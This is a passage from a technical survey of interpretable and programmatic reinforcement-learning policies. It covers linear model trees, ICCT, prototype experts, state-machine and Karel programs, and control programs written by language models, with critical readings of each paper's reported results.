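Distance here means Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences in each variable. For example, the state (0.62, 0.50) is 0.037 + 0.197 = 0.234 from the codeword (0.583, 0.303) and 0.206 + 0.040 = 0.246 from (0.826, 0.460), so the controller at (0.583, 0.303) acts.

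Manhattan distance depends on the units. In MountainCar, the car's position spans 1.8 units and its velocity only 0.14, so crossing the full velocity range adds less than a tenth as much distance as crossing the full position range. Deproost and colleagues describe no rescaling. Dividing each variable by its standard deviation first would be sensible.

Their algorithm listing also mistakenly allows splits and merges only while the episode number is below the length of the final fitting phase, which would confine them to the start of training. The accompanying text gives the intended rule, which is step 6 above.

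### Results on two small tasks

In SimpleGoal, an agent crosses a unit square toward a goal in one corner and must avoid a square pit in the middle. It earns 10 points per unit of progress and another 10 for reaching the goal. If it falls into the pit, it loses 10 points and the episode ends. Deproost and colleagues distilled 85 surrogates from a TD3 teacher network, tested each for 1,000 episodes, and published the rules of the best one, which has 13 regions.

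The surrogates had a mean return of 12.7, against the teacher's 16.6. About 13% of their runs fell far below the rest, with a mean of −8.0. An agent gets this return if it makes 0.2 units of progress and then falls into the pit. Without these runs, the surrogates' mean would be 15.8. The teacher's would be 16.8 without its outliers, which were 2.4% of its runs. Failed runs therefore account for about three quarters of the gap in return, and the surrogates otherwise follow the teacher closely.

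A map of the published policy also shows it failing to avoid the pit from several nearby states. Deproost and colleagues suggest using more controllers there, or more complex ones. The failures may also come from the training data, because all the states are from the teacher's runs, which probably include few from the edge of the pit. DAgger might help with this. The minimum distance for a new codeword was 0.3 on this task, while the pit is only 0.2 wide, so the method could not easily divide the space around the pit more finely.

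The other task was the continuous version of MountainCar, in which a car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. The mean return across 40 surrogates was 93.53, compared with 93.48 for the teacher. The published surrogate has 32 regions.

Deproost and colleagues write that the surrogates also had a higher median, but their table lists the same median (93.476) and quartiles for both, so the surrogates' column probably contains the teacher's figures by mistake. Their other numbers support a higher median. They report that about 5.7% of the surrogates' runs were low outliers with a mean of 90.1, so the rest averaged 93.74, which is higher than the teacher's best run (93.62). A typical surrogate run was therefore slightly better than the teacher's. The worst surrogate run earned only 71.1, but every run reached the goal.

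The results on these two tasks do not show that linear rules are necessary. Ringer and Tokic's tree with constant leaves also matched its teacher on continuous MountainCar, and Deproost and colleagues did not fit a plain tree to either task, so their results do not measure how much linear rules improve on one.

Both tasks have only two state variables, and Deproost and colleagues expect trouble with more, because finding the nearest codeword becomes slower and distance becomes less meaningful. Speed seems the smaller problem, since comparing a state with 1,000 codewords in 17 dimensions takes only 17,000 subtractions. Keeping distance meaningful is harder. Two states of a walking robot may match in 16 variables and differ only in the tilt of its body, so they count as close even if the robot is falling over in one of them.

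The borders are also hard to describe, because each depends on the positions of the surrounding codewords. Deproost and colleagues suggest that a later version should use regions aligned with the axes, like those of a tree.

### Linear model trees

A linear model tree has such regions. Its tests are axis-aligned, and each leaf holds a linear regression.

Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022), in *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, distilled a PPO network that docks a simulated ship. The network receives nine state variables and sets five outputs: the force and angle of each of two rotating thrusters, and the force of a sideways one. A single tree predicts all five. The training algorithm repeatedly splits the leaf where a split is expected to bring the largest improvement, until the tree reaches a maximum number of leaves. The tree can therefore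 be deep where the policy is complicated and shallow elsewhere.

Gjærum and colleagues found that balancing the training data was the hardest and most important part. The less linear the policy is in a region, the more examples that region needs, and these regions aren't known in advance. They began with randomly drawn states, fitted a tree, let it steer the ship, and added more samples from the episodes in which it failed. This resembles DAgger but concentrates on failures.

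The final tree had 681 leaves at depths of 5 to 15. Over 1,000 episodes, its outputs differed from the network's by 8% to 9% of their range on average. The standard deviations of the errors were 1.4 to 1.75 times the mean absolute errors, compared with 1.25 for a normal distribution, so most errors were small but some were large. The largest errors usually came at the start of an episode, when the ship was still far from the harbor and the tree's commands were noisy.

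This tree is still large despite its linear leaves. Each leaf has 50 coefficients, which brings the tree to about 35,000 numbers, roughly a fifth as many as the network. Gjærum and colleagues acknowledge that a person can understand each part of the tree but cannot work through the whole. In their main setup, the network steers the ship and the tree runs alongside to explain the network's commands. The explanations are least reliable where the tree's output differs most from the network's, because they then describe a command the network did not give.

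Linear leaves can also help with discrete actions. *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees* (Liu, Schulte and colleagues, 2018) fits one tree per action to the action values of a DQN, and the policy takes the action with the highest predicted value. This produces slanted borders between actions, even though the trees' tests are axis-aligned. If the active leaf for "left" predicts 3x + y and the active leaf for "right" predicts x + 2y, the policy goes left wherever 2x > y.

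Liu and colleagues' method learns from a stream of the teacher's experience. It updates the linear models in the tree's leaves by gradient descent and splits a leaf when the updates no longer improve its model enough. They compared it with five other tree learners on MountainCar, CartPole and the video game Flappy Bird. CART's constant-leaf trees had many more leaves but did not fit the action values better, which they attribute to overfitting.

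However, a good fit did not require linear leaves. On MountainCar and Flappy Bird, the older M5 algorithm fitted the values better than Liu and colleagues' method, even when M5 used constant leaves. Liu and colleagues' trees still came closest of all the methods to the teacher's return. They conclude that a surrogate must balance covering the whole state space against copying the teacher accurately in the states that matter most for return.

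### ICCT: hardening at every step

The interpretable continuous control tree (ICCT) also combines axis-aligned tests with linear leaves, but it learns directly from rewards instead of from a teacher. *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (Paleja, Niu and colleagues, 2022) introduced it, and *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) added experiments, including some on two simulated highways.

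ICCT hardens the tests in its soft tree every time it chooses an action, rather than once after training. Its leaves are also sparse, and each computes the action from a fixed number of variables, the ones it currently ranks highest.

All the rewards in training therefore come from the hard tree. The ignored weights remain in memory, and a straight-through estimator updates them too. Suppose a node has weights of 2 and 1 on two variables. The hard test uses only the variable with weight 2, but the update uses the softmax shares of both variables, 0.73 and 0.27. The ignored variable can thus gain weight and later replace the other in the test.

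One learned tree for LunarLander shows what a sparse rule looks like. If the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 and the angular velocity is positive, the craft sets its engines as follows:

- main engine = 2.1 × angle + 0.2
- side engines = 9.8 × angle − 0.5

A constant leaf would need several more tests to make the thrust grow with the tilt.

Choosing the variables deterministically seems to help. When Paleja and colleagues used Gumbel-softmax, a common technique that adds random noise to the choices during training, the return on LunarLander with two variables per leaf fell from 258 to 162. Hardening that tree then lowered the return to 62.

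### How much return linear leaves add

Paleja and colleagues trained ICCTs with several types of leaf on two familiar tasks and four driving tasks, using five seeds each. In the ring and figure-8 tasks, the policy controls one car to smooth the traffic around it. The network in the table is the largest they trained, with at least 67,000 parameters. The distilled tree has constant leaves and was trained with DAgger to imitate this network. The hardened soft tree has full linear leaves and, like ICCT, was trained without a teacher.

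| Task | Network | Distilled tree | Hardened soft tree | ICCT, constant leaves | ICCT, two variables | ICCT, all variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 | 777 | 84 | 984 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| LunarLander, continuous | 299 | 185 | −127 | 192 | 258 | 301 |
| Lane keeping | 478 | 395 | −39,826 | 374 | 459 | 477 |
| Single-lane ring | 122 | 122 | 98 | 121 | 122 | 121 |
| Multi-lane ring | 1,012 | 1,249 | 640 | 1,272 | 1,280 | 1,249 |
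| Figure-8 | 1,104 | 1,114 | 246 | 1,004 | 1,089 | 994 |

LunarLander gives the clearest evidence for linear leaves, because the models compared have almost the same number of parameters. The ICCT with constant leaves has 32 leaves and 157 parameters, and achieves a return of 192. The one with full linear leaves has eight leaves and 165 parameters, and achieves a return of 301.

The ICCT with two variables per leaf closes 65% of the gap between the distilled tree and the network on LunarLander, and 76% on lane keeping. With full linear leaves, it closes 102% and 98%. These ICCTs differ from the distilled tree in training method as well as leaves, but training alone doesn't explain the gain, because the constant-leaf ICCT closes only 7% of the gap on LunarLander and does worse than the distilled tree on lane keeping.

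The distilled trees were small, however, with 32 leaves on LunarLander and 16 on lane keeping. Ringer and Tokic's larger tree for continuous LunarLander kept 90% of its teacher's return, while the 32-leaf tree kept 62%. A larger tree would probably have left a smaller gap to close. Paleja and colleagues also did not test HalfCheetah or Walker2d, where single trees lose the most.

On the three traffic tasks, the distilled tree already equals or beats the network, so a gap figure would be meaningless. Full linear leaves don't help on these tasks. On the figure-8, they scored 994 with 509 parameters, while leaves limited to two variables scored 1,089 with 125. The state in these tasks includes every vehicle's position and speed, and most of these values may matter little to any one decision.

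Paleja and colleagues say that ICCT outperforms neural networks by 33% on average on the multi-lane ring. That figure compares ICCT with the average of the three networks they trained, which scored 646, 1,240 and 1,012. ICCT's advantage over the best of the three is about 3%.

Hardening a soft tree after training also ruined its performance when the leaves were linear. Before hardening, the tree scored 289 on LunarLander and 470 on lane keeping, close to the network on both. A leaf's linear rule is accurate only for the states it was fitted to, and hardening the tests sends it different states. The further these are from the fitted states, the more extreme the rule's action can be, whereas a constant leaf gives the same moderate action everywhere.

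In a further experiment on LunarLander with eight-leaf trees, return rose as each leaf was allowed to use more variables. Increasing the number of leaves from two to 32, with two variables per leaf, helped much less. So it makes sense to try richer leaves before a deeper tree, at least on tasks with few state variables. Paleja and colleagues admit that the number of leaves and the number of variables per leaf are both hard to choose, and that more challenging tasks may need larger trees.

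### Experts tied to real states

Constant actions can also vary smoothly if the policy blends them, as a soft tree does. Akrour, Tateo and Peters (2020), in *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts*, give each expert a prototype state and one constant action, and train the policy directly from rewards. The weight of expert i falls with the distance between the current state s and its prototype s_i:

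w_i(s) = c_i exp(−τ‖s − s_i‖²)

Here c_i is a learned strength and τ is a fixed number that controls how quickly the weight falls. With a_i as the expert's action, the policy outputs

action = Σ w_i(s) a_i / (1 + Σ w_i(s))

The 1 in the denominator represents a default action of zero. Suppose two experts have actions of +1 and −1. Near their prototypes, their weights might be 3 and 1, which gives an action of 2/5 = 0.4. Far from both, the weights might be 0.03 and 0.01, which gives an action of about 0.02. The experts' combined share of the decision falls from 80% to about 4%, so the user can see that the state is unfamiliar. A Voronoi policy doesn't provide this signal, because some codeword is always the nearest.

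Each prototype must be a state the policy has visited, so that a person can look at it. Gradient descent can't pick from a list of states, so the algorithm alternates between two updates. The first adjusts the actions and strengths with gradient descent. The second randomly swaps prototypes for visited states and keeps the swaps that spread the prototypes out best, provided the policy doesn't change too much at once.

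Akrour and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks with 25 runs each. With the largest number of prototypes (20 or 40, depending on the task), it outperformed networks trained with PPO on five tasks and networks trained with TRPO, a related algorithm, on two. With the smallest number, the controller is much easier to read, but both kinds of network outperformed it on every task.

Ten prototypes were enough for a four-legged robot with 28 state variables to learn to walk, using 378 parameters compared with the network's 6,544. In the version of Walker2d tested, the robot learned to stay upright but not to walk, even with 40 prototypes. The number of state variables can't fully explain this failure, since the four-legged robot has more.

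Many of the experts were unnecessary after training. A hopping robot relied on only three of its ten experts: one for pushing off, one for turning the ankle and one for landing. HalfCheetah relied on four. But starting with so few experts produced robots that could at best keep their balance, so it seems better to train with extra experts and prune them afterward.

Akrour and colleagues also let gradient descent move the prototypes freely. When they added a constraint to keep the policy exploring, this version usually achieved higher returns, but some prototypes became impossible poses, with the robot's limbs passing through its body. Without the constraint, no run learned a working gait on any of the four robots. On HalfCheetah, one of these failed versions still averaged a higher return than the readable policy, which did learn to run.

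### Jumps at the borders

The action can change abruptly when a state crosses a hard border. The coefficients that Deproost and colleagues published for SimpleGoal give an example beside the pit, which covers x and y from 0.4 to 0.6. At (0.63, 0.50), just right of the pit, the nearest codeword is (0.826, 0.460). With actions limited to between −1 and 1, its rule gives −0.28 horizontally and −1 vertically. Each unit of action moves the agent by 0.1, so the agent moves to about (0.602, 0.400) and passes the pit. At (0.62, 0.50), the nearest codeword is (0.583, 0.303), and its rule gives −1 and −0.73. The agent moves to about (0.52, 0.43) and falls in.

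A jump can be correct, since the teacher's actions in SimpleGoal also change suddenly in places where an agent has to pass an obstacle on one side or the other. To find the harmful jumps, one can run the surrogate, record the states where control passes from one region to another, and compute the action under both rules in each state. One then compares these actions with the teacher's actions on either side of the border. If the teacher's action barely changes, the jump comes from the fit.

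Sensor noise can also make the state cross a border repeatedly, which would cause rapid switching like that of Al-Tamari and Kadour's pendulum tree. Blending the neighboring rules, as Akrour and colleagues do with their experts, removes the jump, but several rules then determine the action. Adding training data from around the border is worth trying before blending the rules.

### Regions that repeat each other

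The MountainCar policy has 32 regions, but at 26 of their 32 codewords the rule gives a force within 5% of full power in one direction or the other. A tree with constant leaves could express most of this policy.

The merging step misses the repetition because it compares coefficients instead of actions. Two neighboring regions have these rules for position x and velocity v:

- at (−0.568, 0.038): force = −0.707x + 0.454v + 0.585
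- at (−0.604, 0.030): force = −0.281x + 0.511v + 0.811

Both local controllers give a force of about 1.00 at their own codewords. But their coefficients of x differ by 0.43, more than the limit of 0.3 for merging, so both regions remain. The position hardly changes within a narrow region, so a steeper slope with a smaller constant fits nearly as well as a shallower slope with a larger one. The coefficients are then partly arbitrary and can mislead a reader who treats them as a measure of each variable's importance.

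A better test would be to apply each region's rule to the other region's states and merge the regions if the actions barely change. One can also replace a linear rule with its average action and keep that constant action if the return on new episodes stays the same.

### Good averages with bad tails

A simple local rule can work well in most of its region but fail in a small part of it, so average return can hide serious failures. The average may reveal little in the I-94 highway simulation by Paleja and colleagues, where the car has to join the highway, change lanes and leave by the correct exit. Each policy controlled the car for ten episodes after training.

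| Policy | Parameters | Mean return | Unsafe lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICCT, 2 leaves, one variable | 15 | 879 | 14 |
| ICCT, 2 leaves, two variables | 23 | 900 | 7 |
| ICCT, 4 leaves, one variable | 33 | 859 | 30 |
| ICCT, 4 leaves, two variables | 49 | 911 | 0 |
| ICCT, 8 leaves, one variable | 69 | 872 | 9 |
| Small network | 46 | 907 | 13 |
| Medium network | 862 | 901 | 0 |
| Large network | 71,426 | 897 | 3 |

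The small network and the ICCT with four leaves and two variables had returns within 0.5% of each other, but the network made 13 unsafe lane changes and the ICCT made none. The ICCT with two leaves and two variables had almost exactly the same return as the medium network and made seven unsafe lane changes. The large network had the only collision and the only hard braking.

It helps to choose a failure threshold before testing and to report the share of runs below it alongside the mean. Ten episodes are too few to estimate that share, because a policy that makes an unsafe lane change in a quarter of its episodes would still have none in ten episodes about 6% of the time.

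## Building the controller as a program of modules

The surrogates described so far, including the if–else programs of π-PRL and DiPRL, choose each action from the current state alone. A program of modules can also store information between steps. For example, it can store a mode, a label for the current stage of the task, and apply a different rule in each mode. It can repeat a block of actions until some condition holds. Several parts of the program can call the same subroutine, which a tree would have to copy into every branch that needs it.

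### A car in a tight parking space

Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize*, trained such a policy to drive a car out of a space between two parked cars. In a tight space, the car has to move forward and backward several times, turning a little on each pass, before it can get out. Two modes handle this part:

- Forward mode: drive forward, steering left. When the gap in front is 0.31 or less, switch to reverse mode.
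- Reverse mode: drive backward, steering slightly right. When the gap behind is 0.33 or less, switch to forward mode.

Once the car is far enough out, a third mode straightens it in the lane.

Suppose that the two gaps always add up to 1.0 and that each step moves the car by 0.1. Starting with a front gap of 0.6, the car drives forward until the gap is 0.3, reverses until it is 0.7, and then drives forward again. Because of the memory, the car moves forward at a front gap of 0.5 on one pass and backward on the next.

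A tree that reads only the two gaps must give the same action both times. It might drive the car forward whenever the front gap is above 0.31 and reverse it otherwise. The car then changes direction at every step, with the front gap alternating between 0.3 and 0.4, and never uses the room behind it.

In the full task, the car's angle and sideways position also change from pass to pass, so a tree could in principle tell the passes apart, but it would need separate tests for each one. A tighter space can require more passes than any training example contained. The state machine applies the same two rules however many passes it takes, which Inala and colleagues call inductive generalization.

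Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* that a tree can get the same memory if its inputs include the previous action. The first test checks whether the car was moving forward, and one gap test on each branch decides whether to change direction. These three tests reproduce the two modes exactly, so it makes sense to try such a tree before building a state machine.

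However, the extra input could lead the tree to simply repeat the previous action. If each pass takes 20 steps, such a tree would agree with the teacher in 95% of states but never change direction, so it would drive into the neighboring car despite its high fidelity. VIPER's weights should help, because a wrong action next to a parked car reduces the return far more than one in the middle of the space.

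### Teaching a state machine

Inala and colleagues did not distill their policy from a neural network. Their teacher is an optimizer that uses a model of the car's dynamics to compute a separate plan for each starting position. A plan is a fixed list of actions with a duration for each. The teacher and the state machine take turns:

1. Compute a plan for each of several starting positions.
2. For every segment of every plan, estimate the probability that it belongs to each mode.
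3. Fit each mode's action to its segments, and search for switching conditions that reproduce their durations.
4. Compute new plans, favoring those that the current state machine is likely to produce.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

Steps 2 and 3 use expectation-maximization, as MoËT does, but they assign stretches of time to modes instead of states to experts. In step 4, the teacher looks for the plan τ that maximizes

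λR(τ) + log p(τ | π, x₀)

R(τ) is the plan's reward, p(τ | π, x₀) is the probability that the state machine π produces this plan from the starting position x₀, and λ sets the balance between the two. Without the second term, the optimizer could steer differently on every pass, and no state machine with a few modes could reproduce the plan.

In Inala and colleagues' illustrated example, the teacher's plans earned the maximum reward of 0 in both rounds. From two starting positions, the state machine scored −0.30 and −0.36 after the first round and −0.15 and −0.04 after the second.

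The experiments covered six tasks, each with a harder version for testing, such as a tighter parking space or a longer obstacle course. No policy needed more than four modes. The state machines succeeded in every test run on four tasks. On the other two, the quadcopter sometimes collided near the end of the longer courses. Neural networks trained with PPO mostly did well in training but much worse on the harder versions. Optimizing the state machine directly, without a teacher, failed even in training.

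A person can also edit the result. Inala and colleagues increased the steering angle in forward mode to its maximum and reduced both gap thresholds to 0.1, which improved the car's performance.

However, they trained each policy five times and kept the run that did best in training. When Rajabpour and colleagues repeated the parking experiment with 30 runs, the state machines solved 26% of the training cases and 16% of the tighter test cases. Networks trained with DQN solved 86% and 18%. Two of the 30 state machines solved all 100 cases in both settings, but no network solved all 100 test cases.

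At that rate, the best of five runs would include a fully successful state machine only about 30% of the time, and it would take about 44 runs to have a 95% chance of finding one. The state machine therefore represents this task well but is difficult to train. The method also needs a model of the dynamics. Inala and colleagues say it suits only policies with few modes, because the number of possible transition structures grows exponentially with the number of modes.

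Neither study includes a distilled tree, so we can't calculate how much of a gap the modes close. The most useful baseline to add would be a VIPER tree that also takes the previous action as input.

### Projecting a network onto a program

PROPEL does use a neural teacher, but it keeps changing the teacher to suit the program. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, designed it to reduce the return that ordinary distillation loses when the finished network does things the program can't express. It works as follows:

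1. Start with a program π, for example one distilled from a trained network.
2. Keep π fixed and train a neural correction f with reinforcement learning. The combined policy's action is π(s) + λf(s), where λ limits the size of the correction.
3. Fit a new program to the combined policy's actions, using a DAgger loop. This step is the projection.
4. Discard the correction, and repeat steps 2 and 3 from the new program.

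Suppose the program's action is 2x and the best action is 3x plus a small curved term. The neural correction learns the difference, which is x plus the curved term. If the language allows only multiples of x, the projection produces 3x and drops the curved term. The next correction starts from this better program, and the final policy contains no network.

Verma and colleagues also bound how far the average program is from the best one in the language:

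average cost over T rounds − cost of the best program = O(σ√(1/T + ε) + β)

Cost is the negative of return, σ² bounds the variance of the gradient estimates, β is their bias, and ε is the error in fitting programs to the combined policy. These errors don't build up from round to round, but more rounds can't remove them. With T = 100 rounds and ε = 0.01, the square root is 0.14, and even infinitely many rounds would only reduce it to 0.10. The proof assumes that cost is a convex function of the policy. This is rarely true in control, so the bound is not a guarantee there, though it is still a guide to which quantities matter.

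The programs can include standard controllers from a library. The main one is the PID controller, which computes an action from the current error, the accumulated past error and the latest change in the error, so it has some memory. One program that PROPEL found for the accelerator in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, uses two PID controllers for the engine speed. They differ only in their target, which is 0.45 near the middle of the track and 0.39 elsewhere. The program reads only two of the car's 29 sensors.

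Verma and colleagues report that PROPEL significantly improves on earlier methods of learning programs in three continuous-control domains, including TORCS. Its predecessor, NDPS, distills a network into a program in a similar language. NDPS searches through program structures, fits their constants to imitate the network, then improves the best candidate using both its agreement with the network and its return. Lap times for NDPS show how much performance an ordinary distilled program can lose.

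Rajabpour and colleagues compared the published NDPS results with networks trained on either the original reward or a cautious one that gives half as much weight to forward speed. The brackets show how many of the cautious networks that had learned the training track could also finish the new one.

| Track | NDPS program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
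| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 (10 of 13) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 (9 of 13) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 (4 of 4) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 (4 of 4) |

On the training tracks, the program took 13% and 45% longer than the original network, but it finished all four new tracks, where that network crashed. Much of this advantage probably came from driving slowly rather than from the program's structure, since most of the networks trained to drive cautiously finished the new tracks too. However, cautious training often failed. Only 13 of 30 networks learned G-Track-1, and only 4 of 15 learned Aalborg.

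Both methods depend on a person to design the language. A language with PID controllers suits a car's accelerator, but projection cannot add an operation that the task needs and the language lacks. PROPEL also has to repeat the program search after every neural update, whereas standard distillation trains its teacher only once.

### Chaining programs in a grid world

Karel is a small programming language for an agent that moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. It has five actions, and its tests check whether the cells in front, to the left and to the right are clear and whether there is a marker in the agent's own cell. Programs can combine these with if–else statements, while loops and loops that repeat a fixed number of times.

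Searching the space of such programs is difficult because changing one word can change the behavior completely. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduces LEAPS, which first makes the space smoother. It generates random programs and trains one network to turn each program into a list of numbers and another to turn the list back into a program. An additional training objective places programs with similar behavior close together. To solve a task, LEAPS samples many lists, decodes them into programs, runs the programs, and then samples again near the lists whose programs had the highest returns.

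*Hierarchical Programmatic Reinforcement Learning via Learning to Compose Programs* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) identifies two weaknesses in this search. LEAPS struggles to find programs much longer or more complex than the random ones it learned from. It also scores each program only by its total return, so a program with a good first half and a bad second half gets no credit for the good part.

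Their method, HPRL, builds a long program from several short ones. A neural policy takes the grid as input and picks a point in the space of programs. HPRL decodes that point into a program, runs it until it finishes or has taken 100 actions, and passes the program's reward to the neural policy. These steps repeat for a fixed number of rounds. Liu, Hu and colleagues report that HPRL outperformed every baseline by a large margin on the original Karel tasks and did consistently better than LEAPS on a harder set.

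The result is a chain of short programs, which can become long. It may also fit only one situation, because the neural policy selects each program based on the grid, so a different starting grid can produce a different chain. Deploying the chain without the neural policy gives up that flexibility, but keeping the policy means that an opaque component decides which program runs next.

*Program Machine Policy* (2023) combines this approach with a state machine. It retrieves a set of effective, diverse and compatible programs from a space like that of LEAPS and uses each program as a mode. It then learns a function that gives the probability of moving from each mode to the others. The hierarchical programmatic option framework (2024) also uses programs as reusable modes. A machine like this can return to the same program many times, so a long task doesn't require a long program. But to predict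 its behavior, a person has to understand the learned transition function as well as the programs.

All of these methods learn from rewards rather than by distilling a neural teacher. The comparison by Rajabpour and colleagues raises doubts about how much the programs themselves contribute. The table gives mean returns (maximum 1) on the small training grids and on 100 × 100 grids. One network receives the whole grid as input, while the other receives only the previous action and the conditions a Karel program can test.

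| Task | Grid | LEAPS program | Network, whole grid | Network, Karel tests and previous action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | small | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| StairClimber | 100 × 100 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | small | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | 100 × 100 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| TopOff | small | 0.81 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| TopOff | 100 × 100 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| FourCorner | small | 0.45 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
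| FourCorner | 100 × 100 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Harvester | small | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Harvester | 100 × 100 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

LEAPS programs transfer to large grids much better than the network that reads the whole grid, but the network with restricted inputs does at least as well as LEAPS in every row. The restricted inputs seem to explain most of the transfer, because a rule like "follow the right-hand wall" works in a maze of any size.

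That network would also be unusually easy to distill. Its inputs are four yes-or-no tests and the previous action, which has five values, or none at the first step, so there are at most 16 × 6 = 96 different inputs. One could list the network's most probable action for each and turn the list into an exact decision tree, with no loops or modes. If the policy doesn't depend on choosing actions at random, the tree would earn the same return. Four of these five tasks therefore probably don't need a program.

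Rajabpour and colleagues propose finding a path through a large grid with few walls as a task that needs more memory. They used FunSearch, a method that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score well. After 21 rounds, it had produced breadth-first search, which stores the cells still to be explored in a queue. This program had a return of 1.00 on both 20 × 20 and 100 × 100 grids, while recurrent networks trained with PPO averaged 0.09 and 0.11. The result demonstrates that FunSearch can find such a program, but the comparison with recurrent networks is not fair, because the program came from a single run and the search assumes that the agent can jump between distant cells.

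### A readable tree over neural skills

Some hierarchical policies make only the top level readable. SkillTree (2024) uses a decision tree to choose from a set of learned skills, and a neural network then converts the chosen skill into motor commands. A person can read the tree to see when the robot switches skills, but not how it carries them out.

This can still be useful. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) note that people can follow a plan such as "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor" much more easily than the forces at a robot's joints. But learned skills don't come with such names. If a leaf contains only "use skill 7", someone has to watch the robot to find out what that skill does, and the skill may do different things in different states.

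Fixed skills can also limit return. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a door-opening skill that fails when a door is stuck and needs an unusual push and jiggle. A policy that controls the joints directly could learn this movement, but a tree that can only select the standard skill could not, however many splits it has. Finding good skills also takes extra computation and sometimes extra experience, so it is worthwhile mainly when several tasks can share the skills.

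### Programs written by language models

Language models can write ordinary Python, so they remove the need for a specially designed language. They are good at proposing a sensible structure but poor at choosing exact constants, so recent methods leave the constants to a numerical optimizer.

In *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis*, Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues (2025) use a language model to write control programs for simulated robots. The model, which has 7 billion parameters, receives two of the best programs so far and writes a new one. The method then replaces every number in the new program with an adjustable parameter and tries 100 small random changes to improve these parameters, running the controller each time. It stores the best programs in a database for use in later prompts.

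The table compares this with a search that keeps the language model's own numbers. The highest possible return is 1,000.

| Task | Language model alone | With tuned constants |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum swing-up | 533 | 591 |
| Ball in cup | 575 | 755 |
| Cheetah | 159 | 252 |
| Quadruped | 62 | 181 |
| Unitree A1 robot | 34 | 153 |

Tuning helped on every task, especially the quadruped and the A1, which have the most state variables and actions. The searches took between two and ten hours on two graphics cards. There is no neural baseline, so the results don't show how close the programs come to a good network.

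The programs all have fewer than 35 lines, but short code can still be misleading. The published ball-in-cup program tests whether a distance is greater than −12.071. Distances are never negative, so this test is always true and has no effect. The cheetah program begins with a comment that lists the first eight inputs as positions and the other nine as velocities, but it then assigns inputs four to six, which are positions, to a variable named for velocity. Anyone who trusted the name would misunderstand the controller. Running the program and recording which tests ever change their outcome would catch the redundant test, and checking each variable against the simulator's documentation would catch the misleading name.

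Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, divide the work differently. For continuous control, the language model writes a list of features φ, such as the body's posture, the difference between two legs, or a sine wave that keeps time. A random search then fits a matrix W, and the action is

action = W φ(state, time), limited to the allowed range

They try six lists of features per task and keep the best controller. These controllers score higher than the published results for CQL, a neural method that learns from recorded data, on all ten MuJoCo tasks, but CQL is a very weak baseline here. The table also includes the teachers and single trees of Ringer and Tokic, which come from separate experiments, so the comparison is only rough.

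| Task | Ahmed and colleagues | CQL | Ringer and Tokic, teacher | Ringer and Tokic, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,959 | −1 | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d | 1,389 | 278 | 3,917 | 1,815 |
| Swimmer | 321 | 28 | 355 | 355 |

On all three tasks, the written controller had a lower return than the distilled tree, so the gap closed would be negative on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. The return of 1,389 on Walker2d overstates how well the robot walks, because it gets a reward for every step it stays upright and moved only about three meters in 1,000 steps. The HalfCheetah result is more impressive, since the robot ran 213 meters and that task has no reward for staying upright. The HalfCheetah controller also has a much simpler form than a tree with 1,024 leaves.

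The method did better against neural networks on Atari games, where the language model writes the whole program and revises it after each episode. Ahmed and colleagues gave the method the positions and velocities of objects instead of the screen image. It scored higher than PPO trained for 20 million steps on Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby, and lower on Pong, Breakout and Freeway. These scores come from the best single episode in each run of up to 20, so luck inflates them somewhat.

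The old version of the Pong program moved the paddle toward the ball's current height and usually arrived late. One revision aimed for where the ball would be five steps later, and the score rose from −8 to +18. But many revisions made things worse. Across all the games, 72% of episodes scored below the best earlier one in the same run, which makes saving the best program essential.

Separating structure from constants also makes a controller easier to adapt. Ahmed and colleagues wrote controllers for Flappy Bird and changed the game's physics in eight ways. Some controllers worked unchanged, and tuning the constants got several others working again. When gravity pulled upward, tuning wasn't enough because the program needed a different structure.

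Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of how much searching it takes to find a good controller, in *From Language Models to Control Policies*. They used language models to write controllers for hot steel rolling, which must reach a target thickness, temperature and grain size without overloading the machine. The language model chose the constants itself. The best controller scored 55.5, compared with 41.0 for a simple handwritten one, but only one of 52 searches found it. In the median search, the best controller scored 30.4, well below the handwritten one.

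The 52 searches took about 27 hours in total, and half of them found their best program within four rounds. Siboni and colleagues recommend running searches of 10 to 20 rounds and then starting afresh, rather than running one long search. The winning controller exceeded the force or torque limits 13 times in 81 test cases, compared with four times for the handwritten one, and it stalled under some operating conditions outside the test range. Siboni and colleagues deliberately left out a neural baseline, so the return lost by avoiding a network is unknown.

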